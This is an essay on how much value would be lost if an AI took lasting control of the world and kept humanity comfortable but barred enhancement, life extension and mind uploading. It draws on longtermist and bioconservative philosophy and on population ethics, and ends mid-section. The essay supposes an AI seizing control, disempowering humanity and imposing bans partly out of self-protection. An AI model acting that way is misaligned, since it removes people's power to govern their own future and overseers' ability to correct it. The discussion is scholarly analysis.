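# What is lost if human enhancement, radical life extension and mind uploading are barred

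## A humanity kept safe but biologically unmodified

Human enhancement means using technology to raise a human capacity, such as memory or intelligence, above the normal healthy range, whereas ordinary medicine only brings people back to that range. Discussions of enhancement usually also cover two projects that no one has yet carried out. Radical life extension would slow or reverse ageing, so that healthy people lived for centuries or more. Mind uploading would copy the structure of a brain into a computer, which would then run as that mind. Transhumanists think that people should be free to use such technologies to exceed human biological limits, and that the results could be very good. Bioconservatives think that people should leave human nature as it is, because important goods depend on it.

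For most of its history, the debate over human enhancement, radical life extension and mind uploading was about whether people should choose them. Very powerful AI could take that choice away. Suppose an AI gains lasting control of the world, keeps humanity alive and comfortable, and never allows any of the three. Longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the very long-run future are a key moral priority, and many of them think most of what humanity could have become would then be lost. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that permanently closing off biological change may itself be an existential catastrophe. Many bioconservatives would expect to lose little, and some would say the AI had preserved something valuable.

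### The case and its variants

This report calls the AI a custodian AI and the world under it the barred future. Billions of people live there in peace, well fed and healthy by present standards. A woman in this world can learn the piano, raise children, do research and get antibiotics when she needs them. She ages about as fast as people do now. She is not allowed to take a drug that lifts her memory past the human range, have a treatment that keeps her physically thirty for three hundred years, or move her mind into a machine. The alternative is the open future, in which humans also survive and are free to change themselves or stay as they are.

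People in a future that barred these technologies might never complain. William MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays on improving the futures in which humanity survives, comes close to describing such a future. In one essay, he and Fin Moorhouse list ways in which a rich, peaceful society could still forfeit most of its potential. One is "banned goods", where a broadly liberal society forbids the most valuable things available to it, perhaps because people think them unnatural or a danger to order, much as most countries now forbid most recreational drugs. Another could arise if the technologies were allowed, because some people might live short, natural lives beside others with extraordinarily long enhanced or digital ones. If inequality is bad in itself, that could be a catastrophe too. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not take a side between these worries.

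*AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three ways people can lose power: domination (an AI holds illegitimate power over what people do), incapacitation (people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives) and disenfranchisement (humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation). A custodian AI disenfranchises humanity by definition. Whether it also dominates people depends on whether its rule could be legitimate. Whether it incapacitates them is contested, because although food, friendship and meaningful work all remain, transhumanists and bioconservatives disagree about whether a life confined to the present human range can flourish fully.

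How much is lost under the ban depends partly on what happens to medicine, which the bare description leaves open. The custodian might let ordinary medicine go on improving, so that people stop dying of cancer or dementia but still age. Or it might freeze medicine at the level of a particular year. Children would then go on dying of diseases that doctors could have learned to cure, and bioconservatives would regret that as much as anyone, since they object to enhancement but not to treatment. The line between the two is hard to hold in any case, because ageing drives many of the diseases of old age, and treating enough of them well enough starts to look like life extension.

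Access to space affects the total value of the future even more. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that flourishing societies filling a whole galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as a civilisation that never left the solar system. If a custodian AI kept unmodified humans on Earth, the confinement might destroy far more value than the ban on changing bodies, at least on views that give weight to scale. An estimate of the loss from the biological ban should therefore compare futures with and without the ban under the same rules on space.

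It also matters whether people could ever get the ban lifted. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as the permanent loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term path and any realistic means of restoring it. They add that this could happen even if people survive and prosper materially. Handing authority to an AI does not by itself meet their definition, because people might keep real decision rights or institutions able to revise the arrangement. If humanity could vote the ban away after a century, it would be a delay, and the loss would fall mainly on those who live and die while it lasts. The barred future, strictly speaking, is one in which the ban is permanent, which in practice includes a ban with an appeals procedure that never succeeds.

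### Why an AI might impose such a ban, and why it might not

An AI that took good care of humans but refused them longer lives would need an unusual mix of motives. It might want to protect itself, since enhanced or uploaded humans could in time become rivals. The people who built it, or who controlled it early on, might have held bioconservative views and written them into its goals. Or it might regard humans much as a ranger regards a wild species, protecting them without trying to improve them.

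In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page of the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss the idea that an AI might want to conserve humanity as people conserve nature. They doubt that an AI would acquire such a drive, or that it would help much if it did. The human urge to preserve nature is patchy. People campaign for pandas while the giant earwig dies out unnoticed, and many would happily re-engineer the screwworm fly so that its larvae stopped eating animals alive. An AI with a similarly mixed urge might dislike some features of human psychology and breed people without loneliness, or without music. If they are right, a conservation drive is a poor explanation of a strict ban on modification, since an AI with that drive might well modify people itself.

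The most developed reason to doubt that the ban would happen comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025). Nesov thinks that humanity will probably survive but lose nearly all the matter it might have used. He does not count technology among the losses. Once a superintelligence, an AI far beyond the best human minds, has invented whatever can be invented, its only lasting constraints are the available matter, the speed of light and the accelerating expansion of the universe. It could then cure people, extend their lives or upload them using almost none of its resources. It also has no use for human labour, so it has no reason to make people miserable as a by-product, as farming does to animals. If it cares about humanity even slightly, it can make human life about as good as a small allotment of resources permits. With a large enough lead, it can also guard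 against any danger humans pose with little effort, which weakens self-protection as a motive for the ban.

On this account, people lose room to grow. Nesov counts about four billion reachable galaxies, of which humanity would get a tiny fraction. Individuals could never grow to match the strongest AIs, because a given amount of matter can support only so much computation. In the very distant future, the shortage of resources would also shorten lives. Nesov's disempowered humanity is almost the reverse of the barred one, because it has few resources but is free to use the technology. An AI could even turn to uploading to save resources. One suggestion in the discussion below the essay is that preserving people might take the fewest resources if the AI digitised everyone and rebuilt their bodies later, when that became convenient.

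All of this assumes that the AI cares a little about humans, and readers of the essay attacked that assumption. One called the balance "very fragile" because humans would die out if they mattered slightly less to the AI and would get a share of power if they mattered slightly more. Another commentator, in a separate exchange with Nesov, described the survival of the human status quo as a knife's edge, since the AI would have to care enough to spare people but too little to respect their wish for long lives. That objection is stronger against the barred future than against Nesov's own scenario, in which long lives take few resources and the AI has no particular reason to withhold them. The ban might be explained by a fixed idea of what is good for humans, which indifference alone does not supply. An AI with such an idea, whether it came from its builders or from somewhere less expected, could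 care a great deal about people and still impose the ban.

Yudkowsky and Soares would call even this scenario a distraction. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they say that a smarter-than-human AI built in a rush is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone. The scenario is a poor forecast, but its probability doesn't affect how good or bad such a future would be. It is useful as a case to evaluate because it holds survival, peace and comfort fixed and removes only the freedom to change.

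### Comparing futures in quantity

Saying that the ban would lose "most" of the value of humanity's future requires a way to measure that value, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use gambles. They set the value of extinction, with no worthwhile successor to humanity, at 0. The open future is then more than twice as good as the barred future if a 50–50 gamble between the open future and extinction is better than the certainty of the barred future.

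If someone values the barred future at 30 and the open future at 100, the 50–50 gamble is worth 50 to them. They would choose it over a certain 30, so they consider the open future more than twice as good. To find the exact proportion, we lower the chance of the open future until the gamble and the certainty are worth the same, which happens at 30 per cent. For this person, the ban forfeits 70 per cent of the open future's value. Someone whose balance point was 95 per cent would think it forfeits 5 per cent. The 100 has to be an average, since people who are free to change themselves may do it badly.

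MacAskill and Moorhouse concede several of the method's limits. It assumes that any two prospects can be ranked and that the rankings obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory, but some reasonable moral views treat certain futures as incomparable. Ranking a gamble higher also does not mean that anyone should take it, because a person can think the gamble better and still think it very wrong to stake other people's lives on it.

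A person who refuses the gamble in the example above may think highly of the barred future or may just dislike risk, and the refusal alone does not show which. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, uses the same figures to point out that most people would think it permissible to take 30 units of something good for sure over a 50 per cent chance of 100, even when each unit is worth as much to them as the last.

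Intuition tends to favour a guaranteed good future over a gamble on a better one. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, compares a guaranteed "common-sense utopia", with a hundred billion wonderfully happy and free people alive at any time, with a 10 per cent chance of a best-case future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction within a few hundred years. MacAskill and Moorhouse's intuitions strongly favour the guarantee, but they reject those intuitions because a pleasant future can hide serious moral flaws and because, on most systematic theories of value, only a narrow range of futures is close to the best. The intuition also applies imperfectly to a future where enhancement, life extension and uploading are barred, because people in the common-sense utopia may do almost anything that harms no one else.

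### What makes a life go well

Where someone puts a future without these technologies on this scale depends partly on what they think is good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts views on this into three families.

Hedonists think that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the simplest, only the intensity and duration of feelings count, so a life twice as long with the same daily pleasure is twice as good. Critics object that if duration can always make up for intensity, a long enough oyster life with constant faint pleasure would be better than eighty good human years, which many people cannot believe. Robert Nozick's experience machine raises a different doubt. The machine would give its user any experience, such as seeming to write a great novel, but Nozick thought that plugging in for life would be a big mistake.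 A custodian AI could presumably build such machines, and for a hedonist, a humanity plugged into good enough ones might have lost very little.

Desire theorists think that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. People who grow up under the ban and never meet an enhanced person may not want what it denies them. They may be like the orphan monk in the encyclopedia's example, who has lived in a monastery since early childhood and has no real idea of life outside. When someone offers him work as a cook or a gardener, he prefers to stay, though his life might have gone better outside. Some desire theorists respond by asking what a person would want if fully informed. On the usual form of that view, however, a benefit still requires an actual desire, so giving people something they would want only if they knew more does not yet make them better off. A custodian AI could also reduce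 the loss, measured this way, almost to nothing by shaping what people want, which seems to be a fault in the measure.

According to objective list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, which is why critics have long called these theories elitist. Knowledge and friendship are the usual examples, and some philosophers add autonomy, which means running one's own life in an informed and reflective way. If autonomy is on the list, the ban does some harm even to people who would never have used the technology. A related view, perfectionism, explains the items on the list as whatever perfects human nature. Bioconservatives can use perfectionism to support their position, since it ties a person's good to being human.

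Which theory is correct makes little practical difference at present, because money, health and education are good for people on all three. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the theories to have much more different practical implications once a civilisation can redesign its inhabitants.

### Whose lives count

The remaining choice concerns people who do not yet exist. On the total view, as Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023) state it in *Population Ethics*, the value of a population is the number of people times their average wellbeing. A hundred people at level 10 and two hundred at level 5 both come to 1,000, so the two populations are equally good. On this view, the loss from the ban is the total wellbeing it prevents across all future generations, whether by reducing the number of people or their average wellbeing. The best-known objection is that the total view implies Derek Parfit's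 "repugnant conclusion", that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one in which everybody thrives.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for people who exist or will exist anyway. Jan Narveson's slogan for this is that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The ban would then matter mainly for people now alive, some of whom might otherwise have lived much longer. It would also change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations the futures with and without the ban would contain different people. Nobody living under the ban by then could say that they would have been better off without it.

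Person-affecting views also make the gamble measure unstable, because the result depends on when extinction would come. If it comes soon, the gamble risks the lives of everyone now alive. If it comes painlessly in three hundred years, it takes nothing from people now alive that the barred future would have given them. The barred future then scores about the same as extinction, and because the measure counts extinction as zero, even the slightest benefit to living people makes the open future "more than twice as good".

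Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill raise a harder problem for the simplest person-affecting view. Imagine a choice between creating a world of wonderful lives and a world of different people whose lives are much worse, though still worth living. If good new lives count for nothing, the two worlds are equally good, which is very hard to accept. A more complex version of the view avoids this conclusion. On that version, creating flourishing lives is better than creating the same number of mediocre ones, even though neither is better than creating nobody. This comparison applies to an open and a barred future with equal populations. Someone who holds the more complex version can therefore agree with a defender of the total view that later generations bear a loss, provided that the lives open to posthumans (beings with at least one central capacity far beyond any present human's) would be better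 than good human lives.

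## The transhumanist case that posthuman lives would be better

How much people would lose from a ban depends heavily on whether posthuman lives would be better than good human ones. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that most people now alive could benefit from becoming posthuman.

Bostrom defines a posthuman as someone with at least one central capacity far beyond what anyone alive could reach without new technology. He discusses three such capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive in mind and body. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, as well as special faculties such as understanding music, humour or mathematics. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond to events and other people with fitting feelings. A man of ordinary intelligence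 and temperament who still played football at 200 would be posthuman through his healthspan alone. Jeanne Calment lived to 122 but was not posthuman, because she had lost much of her vigour long before she died. Bostrom thinks that whether a posthuman would still be human depends on how broadly we use the word "human".

The claim that some posthuman lives would be good is separate from the claim that becoming posthuman could be good for us. Someone could accept that a posthuman's life is wonderful and still doubt that an ordinary person would gain by becoming posthuman. In both claims, "good" means good for the person living the life. Bostrom assumes that humans and posthumans would have the same moral status.

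He also sets aside whether anyone can create posthumans, what it would cost, how risky it would be and whether it would divide society. He grants that some posthuman lives would be wretched, and he assumes a society that suits its posthuman members about as well as ours suits us. His argument is therefore about what a good open future could contain, rather than how well an open future would turn out on average.

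### What people already want

Bostrom asks the reader to imagine a person becoming posthuman in stages. At first, their bad knee heals, they follow difficult arguments more easily, and they hear layers in music that they had never noticed. Instead of watching four hours of television a day, they play in a jazz band and work on a first novel. All of this is still within the human range, and few people would turn it down. By their 170th birthday, they feel stronger than ever and speak a language, descended from English, in which people discuss thoughts that unenhanced humans could not have. They play a game combining dance, humour and virtual reality that is more fun than anything they did in their first hundred years.

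The story proves little by itself, but the argument behind it is that people already want more of each capacity, and that nothing about the present human maximum suggests that gains just beyond it would not be worth having.

The evidence is best for health. People fit airbags, see doctors and demand higher pay for dangerous work. Bostrom cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, in which about 41 per cent would not accept a shorter life in exchange for excellent health, and another 28 per cent would give up at most one month in twelve. People answering on the patients' behalf expected them to give up more. Similarly, he says, many able-bodied people think they would rather die than be paraplegic, but most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. He thinks people who have reached an age are better judges of life at that age than those who have not.

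Surveys seem to show less desire for a long life. In one, only 27 per cent of respondents wanted to live to 100 or beyond, but 64 per cent said later in the same survey that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking. Bostrom suspects that people gave the first answer partly to seem at peace with death. A simpler explanation is that respondents were told to answer the first question from their own expectations of old age, and many probably pictured being frail. Under either explanation, the survey is weak evidence that people don't want a long healthy life. The hospital study also does little to show that people want to live for three centuries, since the patients were only deciding about the time they had left.

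Bostrom argues that the desire to improve one's mind doesn't seem to fade with ability, in reply to the objection that people might want to be slightly cleverer but not enormously so. An extra $100 means far less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but a gifted musician is usually at least as keen to improve as someone with no ear for music. Money and fame may explain part of this, so he imagines people in solitary confinement for life with books, paints and instruments, and guesses that the most talented would still work at least as hard as the rest. If gains in ability are still rewarding at the top of the human range, it would be strange for them to become worthless just beyond it. He admits that he is relying on anecdote and personal observation, and that the talented may be those who wanted the ability most to begin with.

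Emotional enhancement is the hardest to describe. People meditate, fight phobias and try to become less contemptuous of others, so they clearly think that some emotional characters are better than others. Bostrom suggests that there may be valuable feelings that no human brain can produce. A young child cannot understand why adults care so much about romantic love, and present adults may be just as unable to understand why posthuman emotions would matter.

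He acknowledges that none of this is proof, because people can want things that are bad for them. Even if what counts is what people would want when fully informed, nobody yet knows what posthuman life is like. People's current wishes are some evidence of what they would want if they knew, but a good argument or a new experience could overturn that evidence.

### A larger space of possible lives

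Another argument for the same conclusion is that humans occupy only a small part of the range of possible minds and experiences. *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) suggests that we may be unable to grasp what posthuman lives would be like, just as chimpanzees lack the brainpower to understand human ambitions, philosophy or friendship. Humans cannot picture a 200-dimensional sphere, or read every book in the Library of Congress and remember them all. Some animals have sonar or a magnetic sense, and there could be other senses that no animal has. Bostrom also speculates that if Beethoven and Goethe had stayed healthy until today, they might have become "rigid old grumps" who talked only about their youth, or they might have kept maturing as artists in ways we can barely imagine.

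Bostrom's later essay makes this case by comparing the space of all the ways of living open to someone with human capacities with the space open to someone with posthuman ones. The posthuman space is vastly larger, with more thoughts to think, more music to hear and more courses a life could take. Bostrom compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and the sea. Even before anyone explores this country, the tribe could reasonably expect it to hold something of great value.

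The comparison supports the claim that some posthuman lives would be very good, but it is much weaker evidence about a typical one, because a larger space also contains more ways to be miserable or to waste a life. It also assumes that what is good for humans isn't concentrated in the valley. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, who defends moderate enhancement, thinks much of it is. Bostrom would answer that goods outside the valley may already be among our values, if we would want them once we knew them properly. For instance, someone who loves music might already have reason to want music she cannot yet hear.

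### The reversal test

Some people think that making everyone more intelligent would do more harm than good even if the method were medically safe. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that many of them have status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They cite a study of two groups of electricity customers in California, one of which had much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of the customers with the more reliable service chose to keep it, and under 6 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with the less reliable service, 58 per cent chose to keep it, and under 6 per cent chose the other group's.

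We can test for the same bias in ethics by asking someone who opposes a safe treatment that would make everybody slightly more intelligent whether she would support one that made everybody slightly less intelligent. She may oppose the first because she expects people to become bored more easily, or better at inventing weapons, but she will almost certainly oppose the second as well. She must then think that human intelligence is at a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. Such points are rare, because if a small decrease is bad, a small increase is usually good. It would be quite a coincidence if evolution and history had left us at one, so she needs to give a reason for thinking they did. If she cannot, bias is the likelier explanation for her opposition to the first treatment.

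Sometimes there is a good reason to leave a trait as it is. The ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to optimal, because natural selection would have removed anything much worse. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would have to replace clothes, vehicles and buildings. Opponents of higher intelligence can try the same arguments. Bostrom and Ord think the evolutionary one fails, because the disadvantages of larger brains have mostly gone. Food is now plentiful enough to feed them, and caesarean sections let babies with large heads avoid a narrow birth canal. Evolution also selected for leaving descendants, which is often a poor guide to living well. As for the disruption, societies already rewrite school curricula, and they would have to make the transition only once for a lasting benefit.

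The most serious reply is that a cleverer population could do more damage. Bostrom and Ord answer that it would also be better at stopping pandemics and at noticing dangers that nobody has yet understood. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus debating whether to acquire modern human intelligence. The tribe could list some dangers but could not have foreseen poetry or medicine. This is a fair point about unexpected benefits, though the tribe could not have foreseen nuclear weapons either. The argument from risk is weaker if there is a custodian AI, because an AI strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban on enhancement could presumably police weapons instead.

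A double version of the test addresses people who still think the present level of intelligence is best. Suppose a poison in the water supply is going to cause mild brain damage, and doctors offer a permanent gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to cancel it out. Nearly everyone would accept. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so people will soon be more intelligent than they were before it came. It would be absurd to keep poisoning the water to prevent this. But leaving the water alone has the same result as enhancing a population that was never poisoned, so enhancing that population seems good too. A custodian AI that strictly enforced its ban would have to either forbid the therapy or later put the poison back.

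Both versions of the test consider only consequences, so they do not address the objection that enhancement violates dignity, for example. The philosopher Michael Sandel may pass the test, because he thinks parents should have less control over their children's traits than they do now. The most important limit for the barred future is that, as Bostrom and Ord concede, the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide stretch of the scale is more likely to include a peak than a narrow one. Someone could welcome a small increase in intelligence and still think that a tenfold increase would be a disaster.

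Bostrom and Ord answer in a footnote by imagining the poisoning repeated. Each time, people take a therapy to offset the damage and end up cleverer when the poison clears. After enough rounds, they are far beyond the present average, and it is hard to say at which round they should have refused the therapy. A defender of moderate enhancement can say that such a round exists even if nobody can identify it exactly, just as a room becomes too hot at some point. That would be a reason to set a limit somewhere above the present range, but not to ban people from going beyond whatever level they had reached when the AI took over.

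### Whether the change could be good for us

Even if posthuman lives are better, we might gain nothing by moving into them. Bostrom considers three reasons for thinking so, starting with personal identity. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs, even by Bloggs's own standards. But if Bloggs turned into Haydn and lost all his own memories, aims and skills, there would probably be no Bloggs left to enjoy the better life.

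A person can become posthuman by gaining capacities without giving up what she already has. Bostrom thinks she is most likely to survive as the same person if the change is gradual, if she freely chooses each step and if she keeps her memories, many of her basic desires and her close relationships. She should also still be able to use her old abilities, and the change should fit the story she tells about her life. Stopping her ageing would be the easiest case, since she would wake up the next morning as herself. He argues that a standard of identity so strict that nobody could survive becoming posthuman would also imply that no infant survives into adulthood, yet nobody thinks growing up is bad for children.

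The comparison with childhood is only partly reassuring, because a baby has few settled values or attachments to lose, while a woman of forty may have a marriage and a faith that she would outgrow with a much more powerful mind. Some sudden or extreme enhancements might therefore amount to a kind of death. This worry does not apply to slower ageing or a better memory, which the ban also forbids.

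People's commitments could also count against becoming posthuman. Suppose Mr Bloggs is so devoted to his wife that he would never go against her deepest wishes, and one of those wishes is for him to remain human. Bostrom accepts that becoming posthuman might then be bad for Mr Bloggs overall, even if it improved his mind and health. But Bostrom claims only that most people could benefit, and most have no such commitment. Many promises, such as finishing a project or looking after someone, would be easier to keep with more time and ability. If becoming posthuman were allowed, Mr Bloggs could still decline.

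The remaining worry is that what makes a life good depends on the kind of being who lives it and on its way of life. On this view, a clover would gain nothing by growing into a rhododendron, since a thriving clover is already doing as well as a clover can. Bostrom replies that a clover has interests only in the sense that a clock "needs" winding. People have interests because things matter to them, and those interests can extend beyond their present roles. A farmer has reason to look after her crops while she is a farmer, but that gives her no reason to remain one. If the purpose of human life is to develop reason, as a tradition going back to Aristotle holds, then a better mind and more time to use it would serve that purpose.

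He allows that all humans might share an interest that gives us a reason not to change. But he doubts that human nature could supply such an interest without further argument, because our nature includes so much that is bad. Bioconservatives have tried to provide that argument, and the strength of the objection depends on how good their arguments are.

### Choosing a life that nobody can preview

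In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul raises a problem that Bostrom's three worries do not cover. It concerns experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about most. Her opening example is an invitation to become a vampire, and her main real one is having a first child. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Transformative Experience* explains, standard decision theory requires people to weigh the value of each outcome by its probability. Someone who cannot know what it is like to be a vampire cannot assign that outcome a value, and she also has to decide whether her present preferences or the vampire's should count.

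Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, apply this to enhancement. They argue that choosing something for its expected value is rational only if the person has enough relevant information, that people cannot get this information about a transformative experience beforehand, and that some enhancements would be transformative. Nobody can describe what it is like to have an IQ of 500, for example, whereas many people have described losing a limb. It follows that at least some radical enhancements may be impossible to choose rationally on the basis of expected value.

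Several philosophers think that Paul exaggerates the difficulty. If everyone who looked inside a mystery box was delighted, although nobody could describe what they saw, it would seem rational to look. Paul replies that someone who relies on other people's verdicts in a major life decision is not choosing authentically. The verdicts are also a problem because a new vampire may be thrilled, but she is judging with a vampire's tastes. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) reports a similar point from Agar about enhancement, that people might be glad afterwards about a decision that was wrong by the values they held when they made it. This weakens Bostrom's appeal to the judgment of people who already have a capacity, since having it may have changed what they want.

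Blackford thinks that people handle transformative choices all the time. They train as doctors, join the army and have children, knowing that their values will change, and most already place some value on being open to such change. Radical enhancement is different, he says, because no one has done it, so there are no mentors or role models. He calls it "doubly unknown" and recommends trying moderate enhancement first, with pauses to take stock.

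Paul's argument is compatible with the claim that some posthuman lives would be very good, because a life can be excellent even if no one can assess it in advance. It does undermine confident estimates of how good such lives would be, including pessimistic ones. Lyreskog and McKeown accept that a person could rationally choose enhancement in order to explore unfamiliar states of mind, and they doubt that governments should prohibit it, given that people are free to become parents. A permanent ban would also make the ignorance permanent, because there would be no volunteers whose experience cautious people could learn from before deciding.

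### A loss to people who exist anyway

If Bostrom is right, a future without these technologies is worse for the people in it, even if lifting the ban would add no one to the population. A lifelong pianist would lose the option of playing for centuries more and of hearing whatever a better ear might pick up in the music. Bostrom points out that someone with a posthuman healthspan could still decide to die at 80, so a person who would never have used the technology loses much less.

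*Transhumanist Values* argues that as many living people as possible should have the chance to become posthuman, rather than be replaced by better-off successors. It holds that painlessly killing everybody and creating six billion similar people would be a terrible wrong, even if the new people were posthuman.

If people did not feel deprived in a future where these technologies were barred, Bostrom could attribute that to what they were used to. We consider it a misfortune when a child fails to develop adult abilities, and we would think the same of someone who failed to develop posthuman abilities if people normally developed them.

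This also changes what a person-affecting view implies about later generations. Someone born five hundred years into the ban owes her existence to it, but she can still compare the rest of her life under the ban with the life she could have if the AI lifted it tomorrow. If most people could benefit from becoming posthuman, she probably could too, and so could most people in every generation while the ban lasted.

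## The longtermist estimate of how much value is lost

In the largest estimates of what would be lost under the ban, most of the lost value lies in the lives of people who would never exist. Bostrom set out the figures behind these estimates in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). By "humanity" he means Earth-originating intelligent life rather than the species *Homo sapiens*, so humanity could survive a complete transformation of the human body. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that either ends that life or permanently and drastically destroys its potential, and the second kind can leave everybody alive. He adds that permanently ruling out such a transformation "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". According to his website, *Existential Risk*, humanity cannot fully realise its potential without advanced technology. That reasoning also applies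 here, because a custodian AI might have very advanced technology and still keep people from using the part that matters most.

Toby Ord, who wrote *The Reversal Test* with Bostrom, takes a similar view in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Reaching our full potential, he writes, "would likely involve us being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes this sentence as evidence that Ord is a transhumanist. It also quotes him saying that he loves humanity for our capacity to flourish, not because we are *Homo sapiens*.

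Bostrom and Ord both hedge, and both rely on the word "potential". *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, points out that one reading of the word comes from transhumanism. On that reading, we fulfill our potential by becoming posthuman and continuing to grow in population and productivity. Others disagree, including the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who has defended a rival longtermism that aims to keep humanity human. A definition can't settle this disagreement, so the case for an enormous loss depends on the numbers.

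### Counting the lives

Bostrom's lowest estimate assumes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of about a century each. If biological humans spread across the reachable universe, he puts the total at 10^34 life-years or more. If most future minds run on computers, he puts it at 10^54 or more, counting each year that a simulated human brain would experience as one life-year.

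These figures don't measure how good the years are. If we generously assume that a year of enhanced life is worth a hundred good years of present human life, the best open future would be worth 10^56 good present years. Different versions of the ban would leave the following shares of that value.

| What the AI allows | Value in good present life-years | Share of the best open future |
|---|---|---|
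| Enhancement, uploading and space | 10^56 | all of it |
| Uploading and space | 10^54 | 1 part in 100 |
| Enhancement and space | 10^36 | 1 part in 10^20 |
| Space only | 10^34 | 1 part in 10^22 |
| Enhancement, on Earth only | 10^20 | 1 part in 10^36 |
| None of them | 10^18 | 1 part in 10^38 |

Life extension has no separate row because longer lives mostly replace other lives when resources limit how many people can be alive at once.

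The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 10^38. Running minds on computers accounts for 20 of those 38 factors of ten, expanding into space for 16, and better individual lives for 2. Even if enhanced lives were a million times as good as ours, they would account for only 6. But because the factors multiply, an AI that allowed uploading and space travel but kept every mind at the present human level would still lose 99 per cent of the value.

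If humans are allowed to settle the universe with or without the ban, the full ban on changing themselves leaves one part in 10^22 of the potential value. If nobody is allowed to leave Earth in either case, we can't work out from Bostrom's figures how much uploading would add. It would multiply the value by much less than 10^20, because the 10^54 estimate assumes computers that use the energy of whole stars. The Sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, as Carl Shulman notes in *Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019).

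The largest estimate is also less reliable than the others. Bostrom equates the 10^54 life-years with 10^71 basic computing operations, which is only about three billion operations a second for each mind. Elsewhere he has allowed 10^17 operations a second for a human brain, and at that rate the same amount of computing would support about 3 × 10^46 life-years. The surviving shares in the lower four rows would then be about thirty million times larger, but the largest would still be only about a third of a trillionth.

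More importantly, the universe could hold 10^54 years of digital life without anyone being uploaded, since many of the digital minds could be new ones that never had a body. If the AI only stopped people from moving their own minds into computers, most of the total could still be attainable. The lower rows therefore describe a ban on digital minds of every kind.

### Why a common-sense utopia might fall short

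MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar conclusion without counting simulated brains. Their "common-sense utopia" has a hundred billion happy and free people, safe scientific progress, bargaining in place of war, a thriving natural world and very little animal suffering. Its people could presumably enhance themselves, given their freedom. If this future misses most of the possible value, the same future with a ban on enhancement would miss at least as much, unless the ban prevented some greater harm.

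Someone who cares mainly that people can live the lives they want would probably rate the common-sense utopia at more than half the value of the best feasible future. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this view "easygoing liberalism" and think it is probably wrong. One reason is that, by their count, our civilisation could still affect 20 billion galaxies, several times Nesov's figure. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

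How a civilisation uses its resources could matter as much as how many it has, because the best experiences may be far better than good ones. In one survey that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Dostoevsky said that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss of his epileptic seizures. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect him of exaggerating, but they point out that all such reports come from very similar brains, and nobody knows how good the experiences of a different kind of mind could be. If the best possible experiences are good enough, enhancement could add much more than the hundredfold improvement assumed above.

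They also suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several things, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, rather than their sum. A person can have good health, close friends and plenty of money and still have a poor life because of severe depression. In a toy model, the value of a future is the product of its scores on five independent factors, each chosen at random between 0 and 1. The average score on each factor is 0.5, but the average value of a future is only about 0.03. If the freedom to change oneself were one of the factors, barring it could spoil a future that was excellent in every other way. A bioconservative would dispute whether it is one and whether the factors multiply.

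The same reasoning lowers the value of the open future. If only a narrow range of outcomes is close to the best, people who are free to change themselves will probably miss it too. MacAskill estimates that a surviving civilisation will on average be less than a tenth as good as it could be. This factor of ten makes no difference to shares like one part in 10^22, but it could be decisive on less extreme views. If the barred future were worth 8 per cent of the best feasible future, and open futures averaged 10 per cent, the ban would remove only a fifth of the value people could otherwise expect.

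Moorhouse has also warned against assuming that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best must be barren or hollow. Such a future might be our own world with all harm and pain removed, he says, and the joy, freedom and discovery in it would be real. The low shares in the table measure how much better things could have been, and people under the ban could still have wonderful lives.

### Where the estimate needs the total view

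The table assumes that adding a happy life makes the world better, and that the trillionth such life adds as much as the first. The total view accepts both, but several rival views reject one or the other.

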